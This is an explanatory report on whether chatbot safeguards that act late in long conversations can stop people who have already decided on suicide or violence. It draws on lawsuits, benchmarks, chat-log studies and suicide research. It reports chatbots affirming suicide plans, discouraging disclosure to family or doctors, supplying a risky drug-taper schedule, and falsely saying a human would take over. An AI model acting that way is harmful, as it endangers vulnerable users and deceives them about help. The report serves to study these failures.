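# Late safeguards in chatbot conversations: can they stop a person who has already decided on a dangerous course?

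## What a late safeguard is and what it has to do

Many people bring personal troubles as well as practical questions to general-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, and a small share of those people are in danger. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk* puts weekly users at 800 million, so the estimate implies about 1.2 million people a week. Other users talk about harming someone else.

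Some chatbot safeguards take effect at the first alarming message. A late safeguard is a refusal, a referral to a crisis service, an alert or a block that first takes effect after danger has built up over many turns (a turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply). By then the user may have formed an intention to act, usually with a plan. Suicide researchers and threat assessors would both treat this state as more serious than still weighing the act, and this report calls it commitment.

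### How a chatbot produces a reply

The language model inside a chatbot writes each reply from its context, which is all the text it reads beforehand, including the company's standing instructions, the user's messages so far and the model's own earlier replies. The model adds one word or fragment of a word at a time, and each addition depends on everything before it. When the user answers, the software runs the whole text through the model again, including the new message.

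The model does not change during a conversation, so if it handles the two-hundredth message differently from the first, the difference comes from the context or from chance. A sign of danger from an hour ago may still be in the context, but among a great deal of other text, including the model's own replies. In a post on how Claude handles conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic explains that a model reads the earlier dialogue as its own and tends to stay consistent with it, which makes a change of direction harder. Replies that were already too accommodating therefore make another accommodating reply more likely.

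### Where the safeguards sit

The first safeguard is training. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that since early 2023 it has trained its models not to give self-harm instructions and to shift into supportive language. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model during training for replies the company considers appropriate. The effects of training stay with the model, even in products that other companies build on it.

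The system prompt is the instructions that the company places before the conversation. Claude's includes guidance on sensitive subjects. Because the system prompt is only text in the context, it can influence a reply but cannot force one. It also stays the same length as the conversation grows. Anthropic evaluates Claude without the system prompt, so its published scores mostly reflect the effects of training.

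A classifier is a separate, smaller model that scans a conversation for signs of a given risk. Anthropic's looks for possible suicidal thoughts and for fiction centred on suicide or self-harm, and when it detects either, the website shows a banner with helplines. OpenAI also uses classifiers to block replies that go against its models' safety training. A classifier has the advantage of not having to keep up a conversation with the user, but it can make mistakes. OpenAI said that when its system let through content it should have blocked, the classifier had usually underestimated the severity.

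Other safeguards are built into the product around the chat. ChatGPT suggests a break during very long sessions. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI announced that it would send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a model that reasons longer before answering, and would notify parents who had linked their accounts to a teenager's.

Human reviewers are the last layer, and they see very few conversations. As of August 2025, a small team at OpenAI reviewed the conversations of users who appeared to be planning to harm others. The team could ban accounts and refer imminent threats to the police. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police at the time, citing privacy.

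Adding more layers of safeguards does not necessarily make a chatbot safer. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, used privileged access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to compare their consumer apps with the bare models that developers use. It reported in August 2026 that, apart from resource banners, the models were not generally safer in the apps. A product's design can also make a chatbot less safe. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) compared general-purpose models with companion apps, which offer the user a simulated friend or partner. The companion apps averaged 15.1 warning flags per test conversation, compared with 5.0 for the general-purpose models. The study attributes part of the problem to designs that aim to keep people engaged, though the companion apps may also run on weaker models.

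### Four things a safeguard can do

Suppose a man has written that he wants to die, and he asks the chatbot to help him write a farewell letter to his sister. The chatbot can refuse. It can make a crisis referral, which means any advice to contact a person or service outside the conversation, such as a crisis line, a clinician, or the sister herself. It can also give a partial answer that leaves out the harmful part, for instance by helping him tell his sister how bad things have become without saying goodbye. OpenAI calls its training method for such answers "safe completions". *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the aim as refusing the unsafe parts of a request while responding cautiously to the parts that are safe to answer.

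One reply can do all of this at once. An alert differs because it goes to someone other than the user. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature, which OpenAI introduced in 2026, lets an adult nominate one person in advance. According to Engadget, the system first warns the user that the company may notify this contact. Trained staff then review the case, and if they find a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT sends the contact a short message encouraging them to check in. The contact does not receive the transcript. OpenAI says it tries to finish the review in under an hour.

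The distinction matters because people often say "the safeguard worked" when they mean "the chatbot refused", and a refusal alone can leave the man worse off. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) argue in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, that cutting off a conversation during a crisis effectively abandons the user, which may itself be harmful.

### Two meanings of "late"

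A safeguard can come late in the conversation, after many turns, or late in the person's decision, after they have formed an intention. People discussing chatbot safety often treat these as the same thing, because a long and worsening conversation tends to produce both kinds of lateness.

A safeguard can come early in a conversation but late in a person's decision, or the reverse. Suppose the man above opens a new conversation, and his first message says that he will end his life tonight and asks for the letter. The chatbot has no earlier bad replies to stay consistent with, and a safeguard could not come any earlier in the conversation, but the man has already decided. Suppose instead that a student has talked to the chatbot for three weeks about exams and a break-up. In the two-hundredth turn, she writes for the first time that she sometimes wishes she would not wake up. She has no plan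 or intention to end her life. A crisis referral at this point comes very late in the conversation but early in her decision, and she may be quite willing to accept it.

The two kinds of lateness call for different remedies. Better engineering may solve the problems a model has in long conversations. The person's commitment would remain a problem even if the model behaved as well at turn two hundred as at turn one. In the hardest case, which combines the two, a user starts where the student did and is as committed as the man by the two-hundredth turn.

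*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) separates the length of a conversation from the stage the user has reached. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Each conversation was labelled by its number of turns and by whether the user was contemplating harm, planning it, acting on it or recovering. The researchers then scored replies from 25 models against criteria that clinicians had revised for each conversation. The user's stage made almost no difference. Models satisfied 70.0% of the weighted criteria when the user was planning and 71.9% when the user was acting, so replies barely improved as the danger became more urgent. Models scored 68.5% on conversations of several turns and 74.2% on single messages. This gap is weak evidence about long conversations, because nearly all the multi-turn cases had exactly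 three user messages, and the researchers decline to attribute it to a decline over turns.

Commitment can also change. Clinicians describe suicidal risk as a range from a passive wish to be dead, through active thoughts, planning and intent, to preparation and an attempt. Saltz and Leibowicz stress that people move along it in both directions, sometimes within a single conversation. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* identifies the shift from thinking about suicide to planning it as the most consequential escalation. A chatbot can judge where a person is on that range only from the person's words.

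### From the safeguard to the averted harm

For a safeguard to prevent a death or an attack, roughly the following has to happen:

1. Some part of the system notices the danger.
2. The chatbot withholds help with the plan.
3. It points the user to people who can help.
4. The user puts off acting, or makes contact with someone.
5. The harm does not happen.

These steps don't have to happen strictly in order. Withholding help may gain time even when the user ignores the referral. An alert replaces the third step by involving someone else, but it can fail if the system doesn't send it, or if the recipient doesn't read it or can't reach the person. Whether the system reliably sends alerts is already in dispute. The L.A. Times reported in *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026) that testers posing as teenagers set off only a handful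 of parental alerts in dangerous conversations of up to an hour. OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active.

Most tests of chatbots stop at the third step. Rein and colleagues found that models performed differently on each of the first three. The median model met 82.5% of the criteria for recognising the crisis, 94.5% of those for avoiding harmful content and 70.3% of those for directing the user to usable help. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it still missed at least one of the clinicians' criteria about resources. Most of these conversations did include some route to human help (94.5% of a sample of 200).

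The fourth and fifth steps take place in the user's life, so tests with scripted or simulated users cannot observe them. Researchers have good reason to use such tests, since nobody can ethically expose people in crisis to a model to see what it does, but the tests can only score replies. For example, OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it had cut unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80%, a figure that measures only the responses. Rein and colleagues state that they claim no correlation with real-world harm. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) points out that evaluations concentrate on the offer of a referral and leave unclear what a chatbot does after the user declines it. Varadarajan and colleagues reviewed the clinically grounded evaluations of general-purpose chatbots and found none that had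 been shown to predict safety or outcomes among high-risk users. Clinical trials do follow real people, but they mostly test specialised systems and tend to leave out patients at acute risk.

### OpenAI's statement of August 2025

Late safeguards became a public issue on 26 August 2025, when OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*. As Gizmodo noted, the post followed a lawsuit in which the parents of a 16-year-old, Adam Raine, allege that ChatGPT assisted in his suicide. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards worked more reliably in common, short exchanges and could be less reliable in long ones, because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as the exchange grows. OpenAI gave the example of a user who gets a hotline number, as intended, on first disclosing suicidal intent, but who much later in the same long exchange gets a reply that the safeguards should have prevented.

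"Degrade" here means that the model's training has less influence on the next reply as the context fills up with other material. The conversation does not alter what the model learned in training. OpenAI admitted the problem but gave no figures for how often it happened or after how many turns.

In OpenAI's example, the system detects the danger and refers the user to a hotline, so it would have passed a test that ended with the first mention of suicide. It fails later, at the second step, with a user who evidently stayed in the conversation after receiving the number. Before OpenAI said that its protection could weaken as a conversation grew longer, an outsider could reasonably have assumed that a chatbot that refused at the start would keep refusing. A long conversation also gives a user time to move from distress to a plan.

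The company has since reported roughly 99% adherence to policy for its newer models in extended simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier one, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. If that holds up in real use, much of the first kind of lateness is on its way to being solved. This improvement doesn't address the second kind, and there are signs that the second kind is harder to solve. Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed 202 adults who had recent mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support, and found that the preference for a chatbot that escalates to crisis services was lower among those with more severe conditions.

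## What the case records show about warnings that came late

Lawsuits and released chat logs are the most direct evidence available of what happens when a warning reaches someone late. The five cases below all involve ChatGPT. Each account gives, in order, the first sign of danger, what the safeguard did and when, what the person did next, and the source of the information. Four of the five cases have led to lawsuits, and the families' claims in them remain allegations.

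### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a high-school student in California, died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. Dupré, in *After Their Son’s Suicide, His Parents Were Horrified to Find His Conversations*, summarised his parents' complaint against OpenAI. By their account, he first used the chatbot for schoolwork, and by November 2024 he was telling it that he felt numb and struggled to see a purpose in life. They say that in January 2025 the chatbot answered his direct questions about ways to end his life.

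The two sides disagree about what the safeguards did. The parents allege that ChatGPT sometimes refused at first, but that its refusals did not last and the conversation never stopped. They also allege that it steered him away from his family. It told him it was wise not to open up to his mother for the time being. When he wrote that he wanted to leave evidence of his plan where someone might find it and stop him, ChatGPT asked him not to. Fortune (2025) reported a further allegation that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them.

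OpenAI responded in court in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT", and that he had told the chatbot he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it (Claims Journal, 2025). Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes the company's argument that his "misuse" of the product contributed to the harm.

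MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) describes the 100 as referrals to "crisis resources and trusted individuals", so the count treats a hotline number and a suggestion to talk to a friend alike. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports the family's claim that OpenAI's monitoring flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam, while ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. If both sides counted over the same period, the chatbot made roughly one referral for every two flagged mentions. The family's total of 1,275 may include some of OpenAI's referrals, because a reply that names a suicide hotline also mentions suicide. The totals also don't show whether referrals became rarer towards the end, or whether the same replies contained harmful advice.

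Adam kept talking to the chatbot. According to the complaint, he told it about several earlier attempts and wrote that nobody else knew of them. OpenAI quotes a different part of the record, in which he told ChatGPT in his last days and weeks that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted and that they had ignored him. Both accounts can be true, since a person can ask for help without mentioning an earlier attempt. But if OpenAI's account is right, Adam had told the chatbot that one of the two kinds of referral in the company's count, referral to trusted people, was not working.

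Both sides are choosing which parts of the same chats to present. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the complaint used "selective portions" that needed more context, and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. By December 2025 the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed, so the court had to decide what the public would see.

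### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. The previous autumn she had given ChatGPT a prompt, popular on Reddit, that made it act as a therapist called Harry. She asked it about sleep, medication and morning routines, and also told it she was having suicidal thoughts.

According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, the chatbot praised her for sharing this and gave her a six-step plan, which included seeing a professional, writing a safety plan with emergency contacts, and calling 988, the US crisis line. Judged alone, the reply would probably do well on most tests of whether a chatbot refers users to crisis help.

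It is unclear whether Rottenberg ever contacted 988. Her mother, Laura Reiley, says her daughter was unable to act on much of the advice. Rottenberg already had a therapist, so advice to find one could add little. The therapist did not know she was suicidal and needed the information she was giving to the chatbot.

Sophie's best friend found the log months after her death, and Reiley shared the nearly 1,800 pages with NPR. The family decided not to sue, so no plaintiff's lawyer chose the extracts, though Reiley, a journalist, now campaigns for changes in the industry. She told NPR that without the chatbot her daughter would probably have shown other people more of her distress. She was more cautious with the television station WKBW, saying that "we won't and can't know" whether Sophie would have been more inclined to confide in a person.

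### Zane Shamblin

Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old graduate of Texas A&M University, first hinted at suicidal thoughts on 2 June 2025. The chat that day lasted almost four hours and mentioned the suicide hotline twice, according to the Lanier Law Firm's *Amended Complaint* (2026), which his parents filed against OpenAI. In *You’re not rushing. You’re just ready*, CNN reporters Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera found the crisis number deep in a long message that affirmed his right to be angry and tired.

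A month later the chatbot wrote that it was letting a trained human take over. Shamblin asked whether it could do that. It replied that it could not, and that the message appeared automatically when a conversation became heavy. The model may have had no information about where the message came from, so its explanation is weak evidence of how the system worked. But Shamblin now had good reason not to believe the message if he saw it again.

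On the night he died, he talked with the chatbot from about 11:35 p.m. on 24 July to 4:11 a.m. and told it that he planned to end his life that night. Most of its replies affirmed him. At 3:54 a.m. he wrote a goodbye, and the chatbot answered with a farewell. Nearly ten minutes later, another goodbye set off the message about a human taking over, for the first time that night. When he repeated the goodbye, the crisis number appeared, about four and a half hours into the conversation and only minutes before his last message.

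The family's lawyers count five such takeover messages in those minutes, and one of the five gave the number. No human joined the conversation. Shamblin sent his goodbye again at 4:11, and ChatGPT replied with praise and another farewell. He died shortly afterwards. One of the lawyers told Kuznia and colleagues that it was unclear whether Shamblin had called the line, but that the timing made it highly unlikely.

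This is the best documented of the five cases. The lawyers attached the transcript of the last conversation to the complaint, and the reporters read nearly 70 pages of it and excerpts from thousands of earlier pages. The reporters quote a reply telling Shamblin that he would not be weak for staying alive, but the lawyers leave such replies out of their narrative of the night. When the parents sued, OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the filings.

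### The Florida State University shooting

A gunman killed two people at Florida State University in 2025. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one victim, has sued OpenAI over the accused man's conversations with ChatGPT. According to Hindustan Times, she claims that the chatbot "either defectively failed to connect the dots" or was never properly designed to recognise the threat. She also alleges that it discussed with him what would draw more public attention to such an attack.

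She claims that no safeguard detected the danger, so there is no refusal or warning to study. The phrase about connecting the dots suggests that the signs were spread over several messages, and the public summaries do not establish whether he ever told the chatbot outright what he intended. This is the thinnest of the five records, and it rests on one party's account.

### Bowen Wan

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, had severe epilepsy and, as far as the reports show, was not suicidal. After learning that she would lose her job, she worried that her medication was affecting her speech in interviews. In January 2026 she asked ChatGPT about taking less of it. Her parents allege that GPT-4o drew up a day-by-day schedule for stopping the drug in about 25 days and at times encouraged her not to tell her doctors.

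As the dose fell, Wan described confusion, lost time and symptoms like those of her earlier seizures. The New York Times reviewed her chat history and found that she expressed concern about the taper at least 158 times, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*. In some of these exchanges, ChatGPT reassured her rather than urging her to see a doctor at once. The published accounts do not cover how it answered the rest.

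She took her last dose around 10 February and died about two days later. The medical examiner attributed her death to epilepsy. Her neurologist told the Times that, given her history, he would not have considered reducing the drug. OpenAI said the case involved an older version of ChatGPT that it no longer offers, and that newer models are better at recognising when someone may need urgent attention.

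### How the safeguards failed

The table sorts the cases by what the safeguard did and by how late it came, both in the conversation and in the person's decision.

| Case | What the safeguard did | Late in the conversation? | Late in the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine | Fired repeatedly and changed nothing, by OpenAI's account; gave way and was contradicted, by the family's | Yes, over months | Yes, by the last weeks |
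| Sophie Rottenberg | Fired, with no known effect | Unclear | Unclear |
| Zane Shamblin | Fired in the last minutes and was then contradicted | Yes, after about four and a half hours | Yes |
| Florida State University | Did not fire, according to the lawsuit | Unclear | Unclear |
| Bowen Wan | Did not fire in at least some exchanges | Yes, over weeks | No, she kept doubting |

Shamblin's case bears most directly on whether a late safeguard can stop someone who has decided. He had a plan and had said so, and the warning came at the end of a very long conversation. The record doesn't show that nothing could have reached him by then. The safeguard message contained one phone number and a promise he already knew to be false, and the model still said goodbye afterwards. His parents' lawyers also argue that his decision was still open, citing as signs of hesitation that he wrote he would miss his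 brother's graduation and asked why he was stalling. ChatGPT replied to the graduation remark that missing it was no failure. Nobody tried a consistent response, so the case cannot show whether one would have worked.

If OpenAI's count is right, repeating the same kind of referral was not enough in Raine's case, though the replies his parents quote could have undone many of those referrals. Rottenberg's case shows that a sound referral can fail to connect a person with anyone, even someone she already sees. The Florida case is about noticing danger and provides almost no evidence about persuading anyone.

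Wan is the exception, because she had not made up her mind and kept raising doubts. She might still have welcomed a warning on the fiftieth occasion, late in the conversation.

### Chat logs from 19 harmed users

Five cases can't show how often a chatbot answers badly. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines a larger set, the full logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Some answered a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support group. The logs held 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The researchers kept only logs with signs of delusional thinking, so they did not specifically look for suicidal users.

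They had a language model label every message for 28 features, such as whether the user expressed suicidal thoughts. Two researchers then read each message that the model had marked as suicidal or violent, because those labels were sensitive. They confirmed the label for 69 of the 81 messages marked suicidal and 82 of the 133 marked violent.

After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot acknowledged their feelings in 66.2% of cases, discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. It did much worse with violence, which it discouraged in only 16.7% of cases. The paper's introduction and one of its figures put the rate at which the chatbot encouraged violent thoughts at a third, but the results text puts it at 17%. The lower number may be a slip because it nearly matches the rate of discouragement, but the paper doesn't resolve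 the difference.

These rates describe the 19 people, not chatbot users in general. A few participants may account for many of the messages, and the researchers checked only a sample of the labels on the chatbot's replies. The figures also do not separate replies given early in a conversation from those given late. Still, they are evidence that inconsistent answers were common within a group of harmed users, and that lawyers in the individual cases did not simply pick out the few bad ones.

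One participant died by suicide while messaging with a chatbot. Many others had repeated crises in their chats, which Moore and colleagues take as a sign that giving people phone numbers may not work for everyone.

### The model involved and the state of the lawsuits

Raine, Shamblin and Wan all used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. In the logs that Moore and colleagues collected, 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o and 11.8% with its successor, GPT-5, though the researchers could not identify the model used by nine of the 19 participants. The reports on Rottenberg and the Florida shooting do not name the model. OpenAI briefly withdrew GPT-4o in 2025 but restored it after users who had grown attached to it protested. The company removed it from the consumer version of ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about a day after Wan died.

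The cases therefore involve a product that consumers can no longer use, and it is uncertain how far they apply to current models. Moore and colleagues found that GPT-5 still flattered users and went along with delusions, but they had too little data to compare the two models.

The Shamblin complaint alleges that OpenAI tested GPT-4o almost entirely on single messages, which the Lanier Law Firm infers from a document OpenAI published with GPT-5. GPT-4o scored 100% in those tests on withholding self-harm instructions. If the inference is right, the tests could not have revealed a failure that appeared only after hours of conversation, the weakness OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025.

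The number of lawsuits has grown quickly since the Raines filed theirs in August 2025. Axios' *OpenAI faces seven more suits over safety, mental health* (2025) reported seven more in California that November. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) said that a court had coordinated some of the California cases into a single proceeding by February 2026, and asked the public to reserve judgment. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reported in June that a mother whose daughter had confided in ChatGPT on the night she died had also sued.

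Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three new suits on 16 October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. It expected them to join the California proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Wan's parents filed their suit on 27 October, and no court had ruled on their allegations when the case was reported.

States have begun to sue as well. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia accuse OpenAI of harming children, Hindustan Times reports, and Florida has brought its own case against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

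The courts have decided little so far. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to fictional characters, agreed to settle several families' lawsuits over teenagers' suicides. Settlements end a dispute without a finding on what caused a death. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) note in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* that in 2025 US courts had still largely not resolved whether developers are liable for what their chatbots write.

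### What these cases can prove

A chat log is good evidence of what a chatbot wrote and when. The Shamblin transcript shows that the chatbot gave a crisis number minutes before the end, whatever a jury decides about blame. Logs are much weaker evidence of what the person did away from the screen. Nobody who has spoken publicly about Rottenberg or Shamblin knows whether they called the number they were given.

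Causation is even harder to establish. OpenAI points to Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts, and Shamblin's parents say he was struggling months before he died. A chatbot could have made things worse for someone already at serious risk, but no one can tell from a log what that person would have done without the chatbot. Some claims may also be weak. In another suit that Hindustan Times describes, a man alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill him, but prosecutors had already dropped the criminal case against her for lack of evidence.

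The most serious limitation of the case records is that they tend to leave out people who were stopped by a late warning. Families sue after a death, and people volunteer their logs to researchers after being harmed. Someone who heeds a late warning and survives has no reason to sue. The court record would therefore look much the same whether late safeguards worked half the time or almost never.

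OpenAI and its competitors hold the logs that could help fill this gap. Moore and colleagues ask companies to share anonymised records with independent researchers, including borderline cases in which nobody reported harm. Researchers could then at least count how many users kept talking after a warning and how many came back later.

### Users who say a chatbot helped

Surveys include some of the people whom the lawsuits leave out. Peart and colleagues report the results of a representative poll of 2,000 British adults, which the charity Mental Health UK commissioned in late 2025. About 740 of them (37%) had used a chatbot regularly or occasionally for their mental health or wellbeing. Two thirds of these users found it beneficial, and 20% said it had helped them avoid a potential mental health crisis.

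In the same poll, 11% of the users said that a chatbot had given them harmful information about suicide, and 9% said that one had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide. Roughly 150 people credited a chatbot with averting a crisis and about 65 blamed one for such thoughts, though some may belong to both groups.

Subtracting one number from the other would be a mistake. A thought of self-harm and an averted crisis are not equal and opposite, the poll leaves out people who died, and respondents may misjudge what would have happened to them otherwise. Still, the poll makes it hard to argue from the lawsuits alone that chatbots do only harm to people in distress.

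The poll is less informative about late safeguards. A "potential crisis" may be a bad night that a calm conversation made easier, with no plan or warning involved. Anyone a chatbot turned back from a settled plan would be among the 20%, but the poll did not separate them from the rest.

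## Why a person with a plan is hard to turn back, and when it is still possible

For decades, suicide researchers have studied people who turned back from a plan or survived carrying it out. They have interviewed patients days after an attempt, traced people whom someone else stopped, and tested what keeps patients alive after a crisis. Nearly all of this work concerns contact between people, so applying any of its findings to a chatbot requires assuming that the finding holds there too.

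### Weighing an act and carrying out a decision

The psychologists Heinz Heckhausen and Peter Gollwitzer argued in 1987 that people think differently before and after they make a decision. In their model of action phases, a person chooses a goal, plans how to reach it, acts, and looks back on the result. While choosing, the person compares the reasons for and against and is fairly open to new information. Once the choice is made, the person thinks mainly about when, where and how to act, and less about whether the goal is a good one. To test this, the two psychologists interrupted students before or after a choice between tasks and asked what had been on their minds. Students who had chosen reported more thoughts about carrying out the task and fewer about its merits.

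If the model holds for suicide, a reminder of reasons to live will matter less to a person after the decision than before it. Anything that interferes with the plan is likely to get more of their attention, because they are now thinking about the plan. Blocking it may even lead them to reconsider whether to act. These predictions extrapolate a long way from studies of students doing harmless tasks.

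*The integrated motivational–volitional model of suicidal behaviour* (O'Connor and Kirtley, 2018) describes three phases. The first covers background vulnerabilities and stressful events. In the second, suicidal thoughts emerge when a person feels defeated or humiliated and sees no way out (entrapment). In the third, a separate set of factors, called "volitional moderators", governs whether the person acts on those thoughts. These include access to the means, impulsivity, earlier attempts, a reduced fear of death, exposure to other people's suicidal behaviour, a detailed plan, and mental images of one's own death.

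On this account, a warning that addresses only pain and hopelessness deals with the source of the suicidal thoughts but not with much of what turns them into an attempt. For someone who is actively suicidal, O'Connor and Kirtley recommend both relieving the distress and, as a priority, making the person less likely to act. Their model also gives a reason to withhold help with a plan even when the user ignores every crisis referral. They hypothesise that plans of the form "if this happens, I will do that" make an attempt more likely, and that mental images act as a kind of rehearsal. A chatbot that helps a user settle the details could strengthen both the plan and the images.

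Christiansen, Konieczna and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the integrated motivational–volitional model of suicidal behaviour among Danish adolescents*, found some support for separating thought from action. They surveyed 203 psychiatric outpatients aged 13 to 19 and counted how many of six volitional moderators each one had. With each additional moderator, the odds of having had suicidal thoughts without an attempt were 2.21 times as high, and the odds of having made an attempt were 3.94 times as high. The patients were surveyed only once and asked about lifetime attempts, so some of the moderators may be results of an attempt. For example, a person who has survived one may fear death less. O'Connor, who developed the model, co-wrote the paper.

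The predictions about late warnings remain untested for chatbots, because the tests use scripted users, who cannot change their minds. A direct test would compare how the same reply affects real people before and after they form an intention, but withholding a warning for that purpose would be unethical.

### Help negation

A crisis referral assumes that the person wants help or can come to want it. Help negation is the tendency to become less willing to seek help as distress grows. Deane, Wilson and Ciarrochi (2001), in *Suicidal ideation and help-negation*, reported this tendency in relation to suicidal thoughts among university students who were not psychiatric patients. Wilson and Deane (2010), in *Help-negation and suicidal ideation*, surveyed 302 Australian students. Those with stronger suicidal thoughts were less inclined to seek help from friends, family or professionals, and more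 inclined to seek it from nobody. Depression strengthened the reluctance to turn to friends and family. The effect appeared even when suicidal thinking was below the level that clinicians treat, so the reluctance seems to begin well before a crisis.

The pattern is less consistent than the name suggests. *Exploring the Association Between Help-Seeking Intentions and Suicidal Ideation* used data on 7,828 Australian men. Those who were more willing to confide in friends or family had lower odds of newly developing suicidal thoughts, while willingness to see a professional made no significant difference. The design could not establish whether the men's willingness to seek help or their suicidal thoughts came first.

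People give practical reasons for refusing help. *Predictors of not wanting to seek help or information for suicide thoughts* (Mohn, Haga and colleagues, 2025) analyses a survey of 3,251 adults in Norway, of whom 167 said they would seek neither help nor information if they had suicidal thoughts. The strongest predictor of this answer was doubt that they would get good care. On a five-point scale of confidence in the health service, this group averaged 2.2 and everyone else 3.3. They were also less able to talk to friends or family about problems and more likely to say they would hide depression. The question was hypothetical, and only about a fifth of the people invited took part, so the survey may have missed many of those who avoid help most.

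Interviews with people who had attempted suicide support this. *Understanding ambivalence in help-seeking for suicidal people* describes participants with depression and alcohol problems who largely knew what help was available from services and people close to them but were reluctant to use it. Some had found their families judgmental or dismissive. One described collapsing in front of relatives, who watched and laughed.

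A late crisis referral therefore often reaches someone who already has the information and a reason not to act on it. Improving people's attitudes to seeking help may not be enough either. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* cites evidence that programmes to promote help-seeking have improved attitudes without, on average, changing behaviour.

### Narrowed attention and reactance

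O'Connor and Kirtley describe a "tunnel vision" in which people in suicidal distress come to see suicide as the only escape. Ursula Whiteside, a clinical psychologist who has had suicidal thoughts herself, gives a similar account in Psychiatric Times' *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (2025). She describes thoughts narrowing to how to stop the pain, while hope, problem-solving and the memory of having coped before become hard to reach. Practical details of the plan can feel urgent. People in this state do not realise that their feelings may become much less intense within days or even hours. Intense psychological pain may also make time seem to pass more slowly, which would make the situation feel even more inescapable.

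These accounts, which come mostly from clinical observation, imply that a person in this state may not be able to use a long message with many options. In Zane Shamblin's June conversation, the crisis number was buried in such a message. Whiteside suggests that a chatbot instead address the next ten minutes and offer to connect the person to the crisis line within that time.

A reply can also provoke resistance. In 1966, Jack Brehm introduced the term reactance for the urge to push back when someone seems to be taking away one's freedom to choose. Experiments on health messages, such as those about flossing and alcohol, have found that commanding language tends to make readers angrier and more inclined to argue. An order to call a crisis line might have the same effect on someone who sees the decision as theirs alone.

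It is uncertain how much reactance matters in a suicidal crisis. The Norwegians who would refuse help were somewhat more likely than others to agree that suicide is a person's own business, but on average they still disagreed (2.0 on a scale from 1 to 5, against 1.6 for everyone else). They had much stronger doubts about the quality of care. Softer wording can reduce reactance, but it doesn't give a person any new reason to trust a service.

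### The time between the decision and the attempt

Many dangerous decisions do not seem to last long, so the difficulty of changing someone's mind matters less than it would if they did. Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues (2009), in *The Duration of the Suicidal Process*, interviewed 82 patients at a psychiatric hospital in Innsbruck within three days of a suicide attempt. Nearly half (47.6%) said that ten minutes or less had passed between the first thought of suicide in that episode and the attempt, and 74.4% said the attempt came within ten minutes of the decision. In *Duration of suicide process among suicide attempters*, a study in India, Kattimani, Sarkar and colleagues found that the whole process took a median of 30 minutes, and more than two hours for about a quarter of people.

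A user who has discussed suicide with a chatbot for hours or weeks cannot belong to the group who went from first thought to attempt in ten minutes. Campaigners often cite such figures to show that suicidal crises are short and that a brief delay can save a life. However, the slower patients in Innsbruck had a stronger intention to die, averaging 17.2 on a standard scale of intent, compared with 13.1 for the faster ones. A study of patients with schizophrenia, *Association between the onset timing of suicidal ideation and the means*, found more severe attempts among those whose suicidal thoughts had begun before the day of the attempt. The people most likely to encounter a late safeguard are therefore probably more determined than the headline figures suggest.

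The Innsbruck numbers are somewhat encouraging even for this group. Sixty-one patients acted within ten minutes of deciding, but only 39 had gone through the whole process that quickly. At least 22 of the 43 slower patients must have thought about suicide for longer but made the final decision in the last ten minutes. So a long conversation about suicide does not prove that the person decided long ago.

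*Suicide in Italy* takes the opposite view, that suicide is rarely sudden and follows a long, gradual process. Much of this disagreement is about when the process begins. Deisenhammer and colleagues measured from the first suicidal thought in the current episode, and about two thirds of their patients had attempted suicide before. A person can have suicidal thoughts for years and still go from the start of a new episode to an attempt in minutes.

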